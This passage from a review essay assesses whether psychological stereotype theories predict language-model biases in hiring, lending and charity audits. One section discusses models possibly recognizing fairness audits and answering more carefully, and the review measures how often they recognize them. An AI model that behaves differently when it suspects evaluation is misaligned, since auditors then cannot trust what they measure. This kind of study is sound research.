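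The choice of cue can change the size of a gap several times over. When Bowen and colleagues replaced race labels with names, GPT-4 Turbo's approval gap fell from 8.5 points to 1.3 and its rate gap from 35 basis points to 10. Cook and Kazinnik replaced the labels with universities, using Howard, which is historically Black, and Brigham Young, whose students are overwhelmingly White. Brigham Young is also a Mormon university, so this cue signals religion as well. When the models saw full profiles, the average rate gap shrank in all five. The weaker cues did not reverse the direction of the preference in these tests.

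An audit with weak cues and small samples can miss a preference. Vohra and Ravikiran planned 36 comparisons across hiring, lending and medical triage, changing only the applicant's name, and none was significant after correction. They spread 40,726 requests over five models and three domains, while Gao and colleagues collected 48,048 answers from each model for race in hiring alone. Vohra and Ravikiran could easily have missed preferences as small as most of those Gao and colleagues found.

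Two audits can also disagree about the same model in the same domain. Gao and colleagues found women ahead by 0.03 points in hiring by Gemini 2.5 Flash, with an interval of less than 0.3 points either way. Arcuschin and colleagues found women ahead by 2.9 points in the same model. Gao and colleagues used thousands of entry-level jobs and allowed only a one-word answer, while Arcuschin and colleagues used résumés for one software engineering job and let the model reason in writing. The two hiring estimates differ by about 2.9 points, which is more than the largest difference Arcuschin and colleagues found for Gemini between hiring, loans and admissions (1.6 points).

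## Do a model's stereotypes predict its decisions?

The stereotype content predictions failed on race and gender, but they were based on ratings that American students gave more than twenty years ago. Language models might have different stereotypes, and the theory might predict their decisions better if it used those instead. Or the models might have much the same stereotypes as the students but make decisions that go against them, which would mean the theory is wrong about how stereotypes affect treatment. Finding out which explanation is right requires measuring a model's stereotypes as well as its choices.

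### The stereotypes that models report

Ostrow and Lopez (2025), in *LLMs Reproduce Stereotypes of Sexual and Gender Minorities*, asked 97 people and three models in wide use in August 2024 how society views seven groups, including women, men and gay men. The models' rankings correlated strongly with the human rankings on competence and moderately on warmth. Both the people and the models rated women highest on warmth and men highest on competence, the same mixed stereotype as in the student ratings. The models' ratings were more favorable overall, with averages between 3 and 4 on a five-point scale, while the human averages ranged from 2 to 4.

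Because the question was about society's views, the answers show only that the models know the stereotypes, not that they apply them. Asking a model for its own impression is less reliable. *Artificial Impressions* (Deas and McKeown, 2025) had three small models write messages as users with given traits, such as "friendly and lazy", then asked the same models about each author. When the question was phrased as if the author were asking it ("What is your impression of me?"), the answers matched the original traits only 48 to 57 percent of the time, about as often as guessing would, because the models tended to call everyone warm and competent. When the question referred to the author in the third person, the answers matched 60 to 81 percent of the time. The models' internal activations gave a more consistent reading than either question.

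The theory's claim that status creates a reputation for competence holds up fairly well in models. In *Large Language Models' Complicit Responses to Illicit Instructions across Socio-Legal Contexts* (2025), the prestige of 44 occupations explained 48 percent of the variation in how competent DeepSeek-R1 rated their members.

### Word associations and paired decisions

Bai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations*, avoided asking for opinions altogether. Their word association test gives a model two names and a shuffled list of words, and asks it to write one of the names after each word. With the names Julia and Ben and a list of wedding and office words, the score is

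$$\text{bias}=\frac{\text{wedding words given to Julia}}{\text{all wedding words}}+\frac{\text{office words given to Ben}}{\text{all office words}}-1$$

If Julia gets three of seven wedding words and Ben gets six of seven office words, the score is 3/7 + 6/7 − 1, or about 0.29. Zero means no association, and 1 means the model followed the stereotype every time.

In the second test, the model makes a decision involving the same association. It writes short profiles of Julia and Ben, a married couple, and then suggests who should lead a workshop on weddings and who should lead one on management. *Measuring Implicit Bias in Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models* (2024), an earlier version of the study, explains that some of the decisions use people's tendency to praise one group for warmth and another for competence, so that neither option sounds like an insult.

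Bai and colleagues ran 33,600 prompts on eight tuned models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, covering 21 stereotypes about race, gender, religion and health. The models showed significant associations for 19 of the stereotypes and made biased decisions for 19, but the two sets differed. The models showed no negative associations with Asian and Hispanic names but still made biased decisions involving them. They showed associations for Buddhism and body weight but did not make biased decisions about either. An association is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for a biased decision, although the two tests agreed on 17 of the 21 stereotypes.

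To measure how well GPT-4's associations predict its decisions, Bai and colleagues gave it the association test and the decision test in a single prompt. Each one-point increase in the association score multiplied the odds of a stereotyped decision by 2.68. If GPT-4 made stereotyped decisions 50 percent of the time with no association, a complete association, which scores one point higher, would raise that share to about 73 percent.

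This result probably overstates how well associations predict decisions in general. Before GPT-4 chose a workshop leader, it had already written "Julia" after a list of wedding words in the same conversation, and models tend to stay consistent with what they have written. The decisions also reused the content of the word lists, unlike a loan officer's decision, and the researchers acknowledge that this overlap may limit how well the result carries over to realistic decisions.

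Still, associations revealed more than direct questions did. GPT-4 overwhelmingly disagreed with statements such as "women are bad at managing people", but tended to pick Ben for the management workshop. When choosing between a Black and a White candidate, it more often recommended the White candidate for an executive job and the Black candidate for a secretarial job.

These decisions divide two roles between two people, whereas an applicant for a loan or a job is usually assessed for one thing. When the researchers described one person and asked GPT-4 a yes-or-no question, much of the bias disappeared. GPT-4 said yes to 97 percent of favorable assignments for members of marginalized groups and 93 percent for others, so an audit that asked only about desirable positions would have found almost no difference. For unfavorable assignments, it said yes 85 percent of the time for members of marginalized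 groups and 59 percent for others.

The models are also old. Bowen and colleagues found that GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus, from the same generation, disfavored Black mortgage applicants, so at that time associations and decisions were biased in the same direction on race. Newer models mostly favor Black applicants. Their associations may have changed too. *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that reasoning before answering weakens some of the associations in the word test.

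### Thirty-four Chinese regions

Testing many groups shows whether a model's choices follow its ratings from one group to the next, while testing two shows only whether the ratings predict which group it favors. *Evaluating Regional Bias in LLMs From Abstract Stereotype to Concrete Social Decision-Making* (Di, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared ratings and choices across China's 34 provincial-level regions. Six current models rated each region's residents from 1 to 5 on four traits related to warmth and four related to competence. In nine tasks, the models then chose between two people who differed only in region, with every pair of regions presented in both orders.

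The models gave largely similar results. The average correlation between two models' rankings was 0.88 for competence and 0.76 for warmth. For choices, it was 0.85 in work tasks, 0.74 in social tasks and 0.60 in education tasks. The models also tended to favor regions with greater total economic output, with average correlations of 0.76 for work, 0.61 for education and 0.56 for social tasks.

Di and colleagues publish every score but do not correlate the ratings with the choices. For three of the models, the table shows the correlation, calculated from those scores, between a region's average competence rating and how often the model chose the person from that region. With 34 regions, a correlation weaker than about 0.34 could easily be chance.

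| Choice | Claude Sonnet 5 | GPT-5.4 | GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Education, average of three tasks | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.39 |
| Place on an exchange program only | 0.61 | 0.54 | −0.24 |
| Likelier to have a high-prestige job | 0.73 | 0.83 | 0.77 |
| Likelier to have a low-prestige job | 0.19 | 0.22 | −0.33 |
| Social, average of three tasks | 0.67 | 0.73 | 0.51 |

For most choices, a model's competence ratings predict its decisions well, and its warmth ratings add almost nothing. When a regression includes both ratings, the standardized weight on warmth lies between −0.16 and +0.24 for education, high-prestige jobs and social tasks, and none of these nine weights is clearly different from zero. The weight is slightly positive in the social tasks and zero or slightly negative in the others. The theory predicts this order, but the differences are too small to count as support for it. Even when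 choosing a romantic partner or someone to trust, the models mostly picked people from regions they rated as competent.

GLM-5.2 broke the pattern on the exchange program, the closest of these tasks to an admissions decision. It gave Beijing's residents the maximum score for capability and Xinjiang's a 3, yet it chose the student from Xinjiang in every pairing and the one from Beijing in only 15 percent. When asked which student would do better as an undergraduate, it chose Beijing 76 percent of the time and Xinjiang 12 percent. Similarly, DeepSeek-V4-Flash gave Tibetans the lowest capability rating of any region but chose them for the exchange in 97 percent of pairings. It picked them as the stronger undergraduate in only 22 percent.

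These two models may treat an exchange place as an opportunity to share out and undergraduate success as something to predict. That wouldn't explain why GLM-5.2 also favored applicants from Tibet and Xinjiang when asked which applicant to a graduate program had more research potential, since that is also a prediction. It may have inferred that a student who earned the same grades in a poorer region must be more able, a judgment close to what shifting standards theory describes. Either way, a model can rate a group as less capable and still favor its members.

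The study has two limits as a test of the theory. First, in the work tasks the model picks who is more likely to hold a job, not whom to hire, so its answers could be based on information about regional economies. Second, a correlation between ratings and choices can't show that the ratings drive the choices. The competence ratings correlated at 0.81 with regional economic output, so regional wealth may explain both the ratings and the choices.

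### Direct and indirect questions

The prompts in the regional study named each region, and the models mostly followed the stereotype anyway, so naming a group is not enough to make models decide against the stereotype. Kumar, Gupta and colleagues (2026) argue in *Redirected, Not Removed* that whether models do so depends on whether a question looks like a test of bias. According to their summary, models counter stereotypes when asked explicitly and reproduce them when asked indirectly.

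Kumar and colleagues at the company Enkrypt AI gave seven models about 45,000 prompts on nine kinds of identity, including race, gender, caste and accent. Their stereotype score is the share of answered prompts in which the model chose the stereotyped option. The table shows the lowest and highest scores among the seven models.

| Task | Kind of question | Stereotype score |
|---|---|---|
| Choose who gets a role or resource | Direct | 0.91 to 1.00 |
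| Judge which of two sentences is more plausible | Direct | 0.16 to 0.82 |
| Complete a sentence about a group member | Indirect | 0.57 to 0.99 |
| Fill in the group that fits a description | Indirect | 0.99 to 1.00 |
| Continue a story from three options | Indirect | 0.15 to 0.38 |
| Assign two people to two roles | Indirect | 0.07 to 0.98 |

These scores do not support the summary. The most direct task, choosing who gets a role or resource, produced stereotyped answers almost every time a model answered. Four of the seven models had higher average scores on the direct tasks than on the indirect ones. When models continued a story, one of the three options was neutral, so choosing at random would score about 0.33 and the low scores don't mean that models countered the stereotype.

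On average, models refused 16 percent of the direct questions about roles and resources, and GPT-5.4-mini refused 23 percent. They were also more willing to praise a privileged group than to insult a marginalized one. In the fill-in task, they refused 13.6 percent of negative descriptions involving race and 3.4 percent of positive ones. So in these tests, tuning seems to work partly by making models refuse to answer. It can't have worked that way in the hiring and lending audits, where models answered and mostly favored women and Black applicants.

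Unlike an application, the direct questions also contain no qualifications. One describes a village feast, names two castes and asks which person the elders should invite to eat with them. Without other information, a model that answers is likely to follow the custom that the scene suggests. Some of the near-perfect scores are also based on few answers, such as the 136 that OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B gave in a task with 2,478 prompts.

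The last task in the table, assigning roles, is the most relevant to hiring. GPT-5.4-mini gave the marginalized person the lower-status role in only 7 percent of its answers, although it chose the stereotyped group in 99.6 percent of the fill-in descriptions. Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 had nearly the same fill-in score but gave the marginalized person that role 98 percent of the time. The two models seem to have learned the same stereotypes but use them in opposite ways. Of the two, only Kimi K2 followed the prompt, which said to assign roles "based on common societal perceptions".

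A model's stereotypes may affect its decisions mainly when tuning has not covered the group. Kumar and colleagues suggest something similar, since caste and accent, which have one published benchmark each, had higher average scores than race, which has seven. Across all nine kinds of identity, though, the correlation between the number of benchmarks and the score is −0.54, which could be chance with so few points. Gender, with eight benchmarks, scored about the same as geography, with one.

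### Dialect as a cue

If tuning reduces stereotyping in response to words such as "Black", the stereotype should be more visible when the cue is harder to recognize, as with dialect. *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality* (2024) compared models' responses to texts in African American English and standard American English that didn't mention the speaker's race. Every model tested was less likely to associate speakers of African American English with any job. The models also judged these speakers to be less intelligent and made harsher judicial decisions about them.

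This is the opposite of what Chupilkin found with explicit labels, where most models rated Black applicants higher. On race, the stereotype predicts the direction better when the cue is dialect than when it is a label. But the dialect study is two years older, and the models changed a great deal in between. A newer and much smaller study, *Analysis Of Linguistic Stereotypes in Single and Multi-Agent Generative AI Architectures* (2026), tested three models on 15 pairs of sentences. Llama 3.2 and Phi-4 rated speakers of African American English as trustworthy less often, and the models often inferred that these speakers had little formal education.

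Another explanation is that dialect in a written text can signal schooling or social class as well as race, and models respond to both. Names are a better test of whether indirectness itself matters, because they can signal race without changing how the applicant writes. Using names doesn't make the stereotype reappear. In the hiring audit by Gao and colleagues, most of the newer models favored Black names. When Bowen and colleagues replaced labels with names in their mortgage test, the penalty for Black applicants shrank.

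Explicit labels do not always suppress a stereotype. *Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects* (2025) tested ten models, sometimes naming the dialect and sometimes only using it. All ten associated dialect speakers with negative traits in both cases. So indirect cues do not always improve prediction. They may when dialect signals race, but no study seems to have given the same current model the same application with a racial label in one version and dialect in another.

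### Groups that no model has heard of

The stereotypes described so far could all have come from training text. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) avoided this possibility in *Large Language Models Develop Novel Social Biases Through Adaptive Exploration* by inventing the groups. A model plays a consultant who fills jobs in a fictional city with applicants from four groups, the Tufa, Aima, Reku and Weki. In each of 40 rounds, the model chooses among one applicant from each group for a single job and is immediately told whether its hire succeeded. Every applicant has a 90 percent chance of success in every job, but the model isn't told this.

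The jobs come in four types, according to whether people associate them with high or low warmth and high or low competence. Doctors are high on both, lawyers only on competence, childcare aides only on warmth, and janitors on neither. The researchers measured how far each group ended up in particular types of job with a stratification index:

$$\text{SI}=\log_2 4-\bar{H}$$

Here H̄ is the average entropy of the groups' job distributions, which measures how evenly each group is spread. A group spread evenly over the four types scores 0, one split between two types scores 1, and one concentrated in one type scores 2.

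Fair random hiring would produce an index of about 0.25, because chance alone makes 40 hires uneven. Human players reached 0.84, and the leading models averaged 1.39. OpenAI's o3 reached 1.83, meaning that nearly every group ended up in one type of job. Newer and larger models sorted groups by job more than their predecessors did, although they do better on a standard question-and-answer test of bias.

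The jobs assigned to each group usually changed from one run to the next, about as much for models as for people, so the sorting came mostly from early luck. For example, if the first Tufa doctor succeeded, the model kept hiring Tufa doctors. But Claude Sonnet 4 without written reasoning assigned jobs more consistently between runs, so some of its sorting may reflect associations with the groups' names or the order in which they appeared.

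When every group succeeds 90 percent of the time, repeating an early choice does not lower the player's expected success rate, so the sorting is not a mistake given the goal. But models also failed to learn when the groups differed. Wu and colleagues made each group best at one type of job, then asked GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash which group was best at each type. After 40 rounds, the models were right 26.3 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for guessing, and doubling the number of rounds did not help.

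Here the decisions came first and produced the impressions, which reverses the theory's causal order. In the original human experiment, players later rated some groups as more competent or caring than others only because of their own hiring history. A model's ratings before the game could not have predicted which group would become the doctors. An ordinary paired audit would also miss the effect, because it treats each application separately and averages over many runs, so preferences that differ from run to run cancel out.

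The result matters most for systems that remember past decisions, such as an agent that screens applicants for months and sees which hires work out. The effect would probably be weaker with realistic applications. In a version about resettling refugees, adding each person's age and education lowered the index by 0.70 on average, while adding hair color and tattoo shape lowered it by 0.42. Telling models to be fair helped only sometimes. Adding diversity to the stated goal lowered the index for almost all models to below what random hiring would produce.

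### The missing test

No published study seems to predict gaps in lending, admissions or hiring from a model's own ratings of warmth and competence. *Realistic threat perception drives intergroup conflict* (2025) comes closest. In it, simulated people run by a language model rated job candidates and decided whom to hire. Better impressions were associated with more hiring, but the correlation was weak (0.23) and could be chance (p = 0.11). Those two figures imply a sample of about 50, which is too small to rule out either no relationship or a fairly strong one. *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* (2026) found no significant gap to predict, since neither an internal measure of expertise nor hiring rates differed significantly by race or gender.

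A good test would compare many groups or many models. It could use many groups, as the regional study did, but with full applications and real decisions to approve, admit or hire. Or it could check whether models that rate men as more competent by a wider margin also favor women less. The second design would work better for gender and race if the models disagreed about whom to favor. Nearly all the models Chupilkin tested scored women higher, so the ratings could mostly explain how much a model favors women, not which gender it favors.

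## Do ratings and rankings point in different directions?

In Lukk's tests on charity appeals, the direction of the preference changed between ratings and rankings. This seems to support shifting standards theory, which predicts that a group for which a model has lower expectations will fare better in ratings than in rankings.

Lukk wrote 75 appeals for help with medical bills, rent or education and varied the names on them to make 600. Fourteen models rated each appeal's funding priority from 1 to 5. They also ranked appeals in sets of two to five and divided $10,000 among the people in each set. The table compares each minority group with White claimants, with 95 percent intervals in brackets. A positive figure means the models favored the minority group.

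| Group | Rating gap, in points | Ranking gap, in positions |
|---|---|---|
| Black | +0.09 (0.05 to 0.14) | No reliable difference |
| Hispanic | +0.06 (0.02 to 0.11) | −0.044 (−0.090 to 0.002) |
| Asian | +0.05 (0.005 to 0.09) | −0.067 (−0.116 to −0.017) |

These gaps are small. A rating gap of 0.09 is equivalent to giving one extra point to about one in every 11 Black claimants. A ranking gap of 0.067 positions is equivalent to moving a White claimant past a neighboring Asian one in about one of every 30 rankings. The reason for needing help mattered far more. When dividing the money, models gave people whose need had an outside cause, such as a layoff, $469 more on average than people whose own choices had caused it.

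Only Asian claimants clearly went from an advantage in ratings to a disadvantage in rankings. Black claimants had the largest advantage in ratings and no reliable disadvantage in rankings, which fits a partial shift in standards but is not a reversal.

It is also unclear which quality the models would have to expect less of. If it is need, a model might expect less of it from Asian claimants, who are stereotyped as competent and successful. But the same model should then expect more need from Black claimants and rank them above White claimants, which did not happen. If it is deservingness, Black claimants should have ranked below White claimants, which did not happen either.

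### The same comparison in hiring, lending and triage

Vohra and Ravikiran tested whether the reversal occurs in hiring, lending and medical triage. They put Lukk's 40 names on 12 applications from each domain and gave them to five recent models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra. The models rated each application from 1 to 5, made a yes-or-no decision about it, and ranked applications in sets of four. None of the 36 planned comparisons showed a significant difference between groups.

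The main test, chosen before any data were collected, was whether the gap between Black and White job applicants changes direction between ratings and rankings. The gap did not change direction, and Black applicants did 0.01 standard deviations better in ratings than in rankings, with an interval from −0.15 to 0.17. That interval is wide enough to include a reversal as large as Lukk's, so the main test alone proves little.

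When a set contained one application under four names, the models tied all four every time, so the rankings couldn't show whether they preferred any group. To disguise the comparison, the test instead used sets of four applications of different quality, each under a name from a different racial group. A single ranking can't show bias, because the applicant in last place may simply have the weakest application. But over 150 sets per domain, each group had every level of quality and every position in the list given to the model equally often, so any remaining gap between groups would have to come from the names.

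Vohra and Ravikiran tested whether this method could detect a bias by planting artificial disparities of four sizes in the triage rankings. Their analysis recovered 96 percent of the largest disparity and 76 percent of one half that size. The other two were a fifth and a tenth the size of the largest, and their intervals included zero. Lukk's gaps are about as small as those two, so the method could easily miss them without more data.

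They therefore added equivalence tests, which check whether the data rule out a gap of a given size. They used Lukk's results to set the sizes in advance, at 0.090 points for ratings and 0.067 positions for rankings. If the whole 90 percent interval around an estimate lies within that distance of zero, a gap as large as Lukk's is very unlikely.

The hiring rankings passed this test after the researchers added 600 sets to the original 150. In the combined data, Black applicants ranked 0.008 positions ahead of White applicants, with a 90 percent interval from about 0.036 positions behind to 0.052 ahead. The researchers disclose that they decided to add the sets after seeing their first result, so this evidence is slightly weaker than evidence from a test planned from the start.

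Vohra and Ravikiran collected no extra rankings for lending or triage. The smallest gaps they could reliably detect were 0.132 positions in lending and 0.232 in triage, so they could have missed a penalty of 0.067 in either domain. For hiring, they report an equivalence test only for Black applicants, whereas Lukk found the ranking penalty for Asian claimants.

In the ratings, Black applicants were ahead by 0.047 points in hiring, 0.045 in lending and 0.003 in triage. Taken individually, the hiring and lending intervals exclude zero, so a small advantage may well exist. The equivalence test narrowly ruled out an advantage as large as Lukk's in hiring.

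These figures limit how far the models could have shifted their standards. For Black job applicants, the rating advantage exceeds the ranking advantage by about 0.03 standard deviations. If the two estimates are independent, the 95 percent interval is about −0.03 to 0.09. In the Chicago experiment by Bosak and colleagues, changing the scale moved the gap between men and women by 0.58 standard deviations. That experiment concerned gender and stated it outright, and a name is a weaker cue. Still, a shift close to that size would have been easy to detect.

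When Vohra and Ravikiran gave Lukk's appeals to their five models, the differences were in the same directions as Lukk's. Asian claimants ranked 0.064 positions behind White claimants, and Black claimants were rated 0.193 points higher than White claimants, but both intervals include zero. The reversal may therefore be specific to charity appeals, or to how Lukk wrote these.

### Ties and forced choices

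The two studies may also disagree because Vohra and Ravikiran told the models that they could give equal ranks, while Lukk's instructions left no valid way to do so. Some models tied claimants anyway, in 6.8 percent of the sets where only race varied and 13.6 percent of those where only gender varied. Lukk excluded these answers, but counting them would have changed the race gaps in rankings by at most 0.002 positions.

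Banning ties can have a much larger effect than that. *Beyond the Name* (Chen and Xiao, 2026) tested nine open models on Australian résumés that signaled ethnic background only through activities and interests. When the models had to choose between two candidates, minority candidates appeared to be selected at only 0.39 times the rate of Anglo candidates. When the models could declare a tie, seven of the nine did so in at least 94 percent of comparisons, and the disparity disappeared. When the models rated résumés one at a time, any effect of ethnicity common to the models was below 0.13 points out of 100.

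Chen and Xiao call the disparity spurious. They found that forced choices depended heavily on which candidate came first and on whether a résumé included an activities section at all. But a tie option can hide a weak preference, because a model with a slight leaning may still answer "tie". Audits with and without a tie option therefore measure different things. If an employer has one vacancy and two equally good applicants, the forced choice is closer to the real decision.

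The ban on ties probably does not explain Lukk's ranking penalty. Vohra and Ravikiran recalculated the penalty from Lukk's data and found that Asian claimants ranked 0.050 positions behind when the appeals were identical and 0.075 behind when they differed. If the penalty came from forcing models to separate identical appeals, it should have been larger when the appeals were identical.

A larger hiring study, *Small Changes, Big Impact* (Tan, Khoo and colleagues, 2026), compared the two formats with ties allowed. It gave 18 models 4,100 résumés based on job advertisements in Singapore. The résumés had no names but hinted at ethnicity and gender through languages, volunteering and hobbies. The models compared each résumé with a version that lacked these hints, and also scored every résumé individually. Both formats favored the hints associated with Chinese and Caucasian men, so the study found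 no reversal between scores and comparisons. The audits described earlier usually favored women and minorities instead.

### Women gain more in choices than in ratings

For gender, the difference between formats is the opposite of what the theory predicts. Rozado (2026), in *Gender and positional biases in LLM-based hiring decisions*, had 22 models choose between two résumés for the same profession, one under a man's name and one under a woman's. Each pair appeared twice with the names swapped, so differences between the résumés could not favor either gender overall. Across 70 professions, the models chose the woman 56.9 percent of the time. The preference disappeared when neutral labels replaced the names and each gender had each label equally often.

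The same models also rated the résumés one at a time from 1 to 10. Women scored 0.09 standard deviations higher, but the difference was not significant for any single model. If résumé quality were normally distributed and a model always chose the résumé it would rate higher, this difference would lead it to choose the woman about 53 percent of the time. The remaining 4 percentage points of the preference for women seem to come from choosing between résumés rather than rating them separately.

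The theory could fit these results only if models expected more of women than of men. But when asked about society's stereotypes, models rate men as more competent.

Rozado's *Fairness in AI Decisions About People* (2026) gives another reason to doubt that models expect women to perform better than men. Twenty models chose between a man and a woman in 24 situations. In 12 of these, the chosen person received a benefit, such as a mortgage, a promotion or a place at an elite university, and the models chose the woman 56.4 percent of the time. In the other 12, the chosen person lost something, for instance by being laid off or evicted, and the models chose the man only 51.3 percent of the time. If models thought women were better employees and tenants, they should have picked men for layoffs and evictions about as often as they picked women for benefits. They seem to favor women mainly when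 choosing who receives a benefit.

The same report also tested race and found no penalty for minorities in forced choices. White candidates won benefits slightly less often than others when the documents stated ethnicity, and about equally often when only names signaled it.

Models sometimes favor women even when they rate résumés one at a time. In *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions*, Hoffstedde, Hirota and colleagues (2026) had five models score 60 résumés in a standard Japanese format under 12 pairs of names. Women scored 0.162 points higher on a scale from 1 to 10. This is about 0.22 standard deviations of the paired score differences, which appears to be more than twice Rozado's figure. GPT-4o had the largest gap, and only Llama 3.3 70B had no significant gap. Telling the models to disregard gender made no meaningful difference.

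A likely reason the gap is larger in choices is that models have to separate candidates they would otherwise rate the same. A model applying the same standards in both tasks can give two résumés 8 out of 10, but if it has to pick one, even a faint preference for women can decide. This would also explain why the disparity that Chen and Xiao found vanished when they allowed ties. Researchers could test this by repeating Rozado's choice experiment with a tie option and checking whether women's advantage shrinks to what the ratings imply.

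### Order effects

Order effects could also make comparisons differ from single ratings, which involve no order. In Rozado's résumé study, the models chose the candidate listed first 63.5 percent of the time, so order had a larger effect than gender. In the disguised rankings by Vohra and Ravikiran, being listed first improved rank by 0.11 positions. Measured in standard deviations, that effect is about twice their largest demographic gap, although this difference could be due to chance.

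In *Fragile preferences*, Yin, Vardi and Choudhary (2026) found that the direction of the order effect depends on résumé quality. Three older models tended to choose the first of two strong résumés but the second of two weak ones. When comparing a man with a woman, GPT-4o-mini chose the candidate in the favored position 92.8 percent of the time. That figure overstates how much order matters in general, because Yin and colleagues had selected résumés for which order changed the answer. Offering a tie option did not eliminate the effect.

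The order of the candidates can't have created a false group preference in the studies by Lukk, Rozado, and Vohra and Ravikiran, because all of them balanced it. But balancing can hide a slight preference, because a model that always picks the first candidate will choose each group exactly half the time even if it slightly prefers one of them. Yin and colleagues showed this by repeating the same questions with more randomness in the answers. The model then chose one résumé 1.5 times as often as the other, although it had previously chosen between them by order alone.

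Order effects therefore tend to shrink the measured gaps between groups in comparisons. They could help explain why Black claimants' advantage in Lukk's ratings disappeared in the rankings, but they can't explain why Asian claimants fell behind or why women gained more in choices than in ratings.

### Models that recognize the test

A model may also detect an audit and answer more carefully than usual. Lukk suspects this because the typical model always split the $10,000 equally when the appeals in a set differed only in race, but did so in only 2 percent of sets when the appeals also described different situations. The average gap between White claimants and the other groups then rose from $36 to $121.

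The increase is weaker evidence of hidden bias than it seems. Lukk averaged the size of each model's gap and ignored its direction, so random variation raises the average. That variation is zero when models split the money equally, but it can be large when the appeals describe different situations. Because the averages ignore direction, they also can't show whether minorities received less money, as shifting standards theory predicts.

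Equal splits may not be a response to race or gender in particular either. Lukk notes that models rarely split the money equally when the appeals differed only in the cause of the need, but this is weak evidence because the cause is arguably relevant to who should get help. Vohra and Ravikiran used a better control, sets of applications that differed only in a hobby or a neighborhood. The models tied those every time too, so they may tie any applications that have no relevant differences.

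Vohra and Ravikiran also showed models the earlier requests and asked what each had been for. When the question was open-ended, the models described 89 percent of the sets that differed only in race as tests of fairness or bias, and the same share of the sets that differed only in a hobby or neighborhood. They described only 2 percent of the disguised sets and none of the single applications that way.

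When asked to choose from a list of possible purposes, the models picked the fairness test for 70 percent of the disguised sets. But they also picked it for 74 percent of similar sets in which all the names came from the same group, so the list seems to have prompted the answer. The open-ended question is probably a better measure of whether the models recognized the test, although a model could recognize a test without mentioning it.

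On that evidence, recognition does not explain the small difference between single ratings and disguised rankings, because the models rarely recognized either as a test. Recognition is a more serious problem for paired choices that label one candidate male and the other female. To explain those results, it would have to make models favor women, since treating both candidates alike would produce parity. In Rozado's résumé study, adding an explicit gender label to the names raised the share of women chosen from 56.9 to 58.9 percent. The models could have been reacting to an obvious test or just to a clearer gender cue.

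### A different bar for each group

*Evaluating LLM Behavior in Hiring* (Hoffmann, Jouffroy and colleagues, 2026) partly tests the theory's other half, the lower bar for promise and the higher bar for proof, because it measures how much each qualification counts for each group. The researchers created 10,800 profiles of freelance web developers in France. Gemini 2.0 Flash then scored each profile against 16 projects, using a scale from 0 to 10 to represent the chance that the client would hire the freelancer.

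On average, names made almost no difference. Compared with men with European names, women scored 0.002 points higher and men with Arabic names scored 0.001 higher. But there were small differences within particular profiles. With a profile that matched the project perfectly, a man with an Arabic name scored 0.026 points below an otherwise identical man with a European name. When both had too little experience, the man with the Arabic name scored about 0.045 higher. The model therefore seems to score weak candidates with Arabic names higher than their European-named counterparts and strong ones lower, as the theory predicts.

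Other results do not fit the idea of a lower bar for promise. When neither man had a record of past projects on the platform, the one with the Arabic name scored about 0.094 points lower, although a lower bar should have helped him. The model was more lenient with women when they lacked experience or a master's degree, but harsher when they charged too little or came from another industry.

All these differences are tiny compared with the 2.25 points that a freelancer lost for having too little experience. They reach statistical significance because the model scored 172,800 combinations of profile and project. They also come from one model, and tuning may change how much credentials count. When Hoffmann and colleagues had the model rank three freelancers at a time, names mattered more than in single scores, but Hoffmann and colleagues report only how much names mattered, not which group gained.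 In a separate test on copywriting, a field with mostly female freelancers, women scored significantly lower than men on average, the opposite of what we would expect if the model favored people who fit a job's stereotype.

Shortlisting is another test of the lower bar. In the yes-or-no decisions that Vohra and Ravikiran collected, the models shortlisted 56 percent of job applicants. They shortlisted Black applicants 0.2 percentage points less often than White applicants, with an interval from −0.5 to 0.2, so any advantage for Black applicants is probably very small. But a set of 12 résumés may include few borderline applicants, for whom a different bar matters.

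The callback audit by Gao and colleagues covered many more jobs, and most of the newer models it tested did favor Black names. That result fits a lower bar for the shortlist. But in the experiments by Arcuschin and colleagues, models also favored minority applicants in final decisions on loans and university places, where the theory predicts a higher bar. A general preference for these groups explains both results more simply.

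Neither half of the theory therefore predicts well which group a model will favor. The change of scale has been tested more fairly, but it fails for women, and its effect for Black job applicants is at most very small. Its best support is Lukk's result for Asian claimants, which no one has confirmed outside charitable aid. The evidence for and against the idea of different bars is weaker, because no audit seems to have had the same models first shortlist and then hire from a pool with many borderline applicants.

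## Models compared before and after preference training

Current models mostly favor women and Black applicants, and Arcuschin and colleagues suggest that safety training may have overcorrected an older bias. Whether it did depends on which groups the models favored before training. The idea also needs an explanation of why training would overcorrect.

### Why people overcorrect

The psychologists Duane Wegener and Richard Petty developed a theory of how people try to remove bias from their own judgments. According to *Flexible Correction Processes in Social Judgment* (Petty, Wegener and White, 1998), people have to look for a bias, find a possible source, form a belief about the bias's direction and size, and then be willing and able to adjust for it. They adjust for the bias they believe they have, which may differ from their actual bias.

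In a simplified version of the theory, the gap after correction is the actual bias minus the believed bias. The figures below are invented, and a minus sign means the group is at a disadvantage.

| Actual bias | Believed bias | Gap after correction | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| −6 | −6 | 0 | Removal |
| −6 | −10 | +4 | Overcorrection |
| 0 | −4 | +4 | A new preference |
| +1 | −3 | +4 | Amplification |

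The last row matters most for language models. If developers wrongly assume that a model is biased against women, their correction could amplify an existing preference for women.

Petty and colleagues showed that people correct for biases they don't have. In one experiment, 56 students at Ohio State University read a speech in favor of new exams. The speaker had either praised or insulted the university's students. Students with a reason to think hard about the proposal judged it about the same in both cases. But when the researchers told students not to let their feelings about the speaker influence them, the rude speaker became more persuasive. Each condition had only about seven students. The researchers also excluded students who took part after Ohio State lost a football game to the speaker's former university, and those students did not correct at all.

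People also correct more when the source of bias is obvious. *The smell of bias* reports three studies with 333 undergraduates. Those warned that something was biasing them always corrected. Those told to correct only if they suspected a bias did so when its source was obvious but not when it was subtle. If models behave similarly, they should favor marginalized groups more when an application states the group than when only a name suggests it. The evidence is mixed. Adding gender labels to names slightly increased the preference for women in Rozado's résumé test, but race labels increased the penalty for Black applicants in the 2024 mortgage audit.

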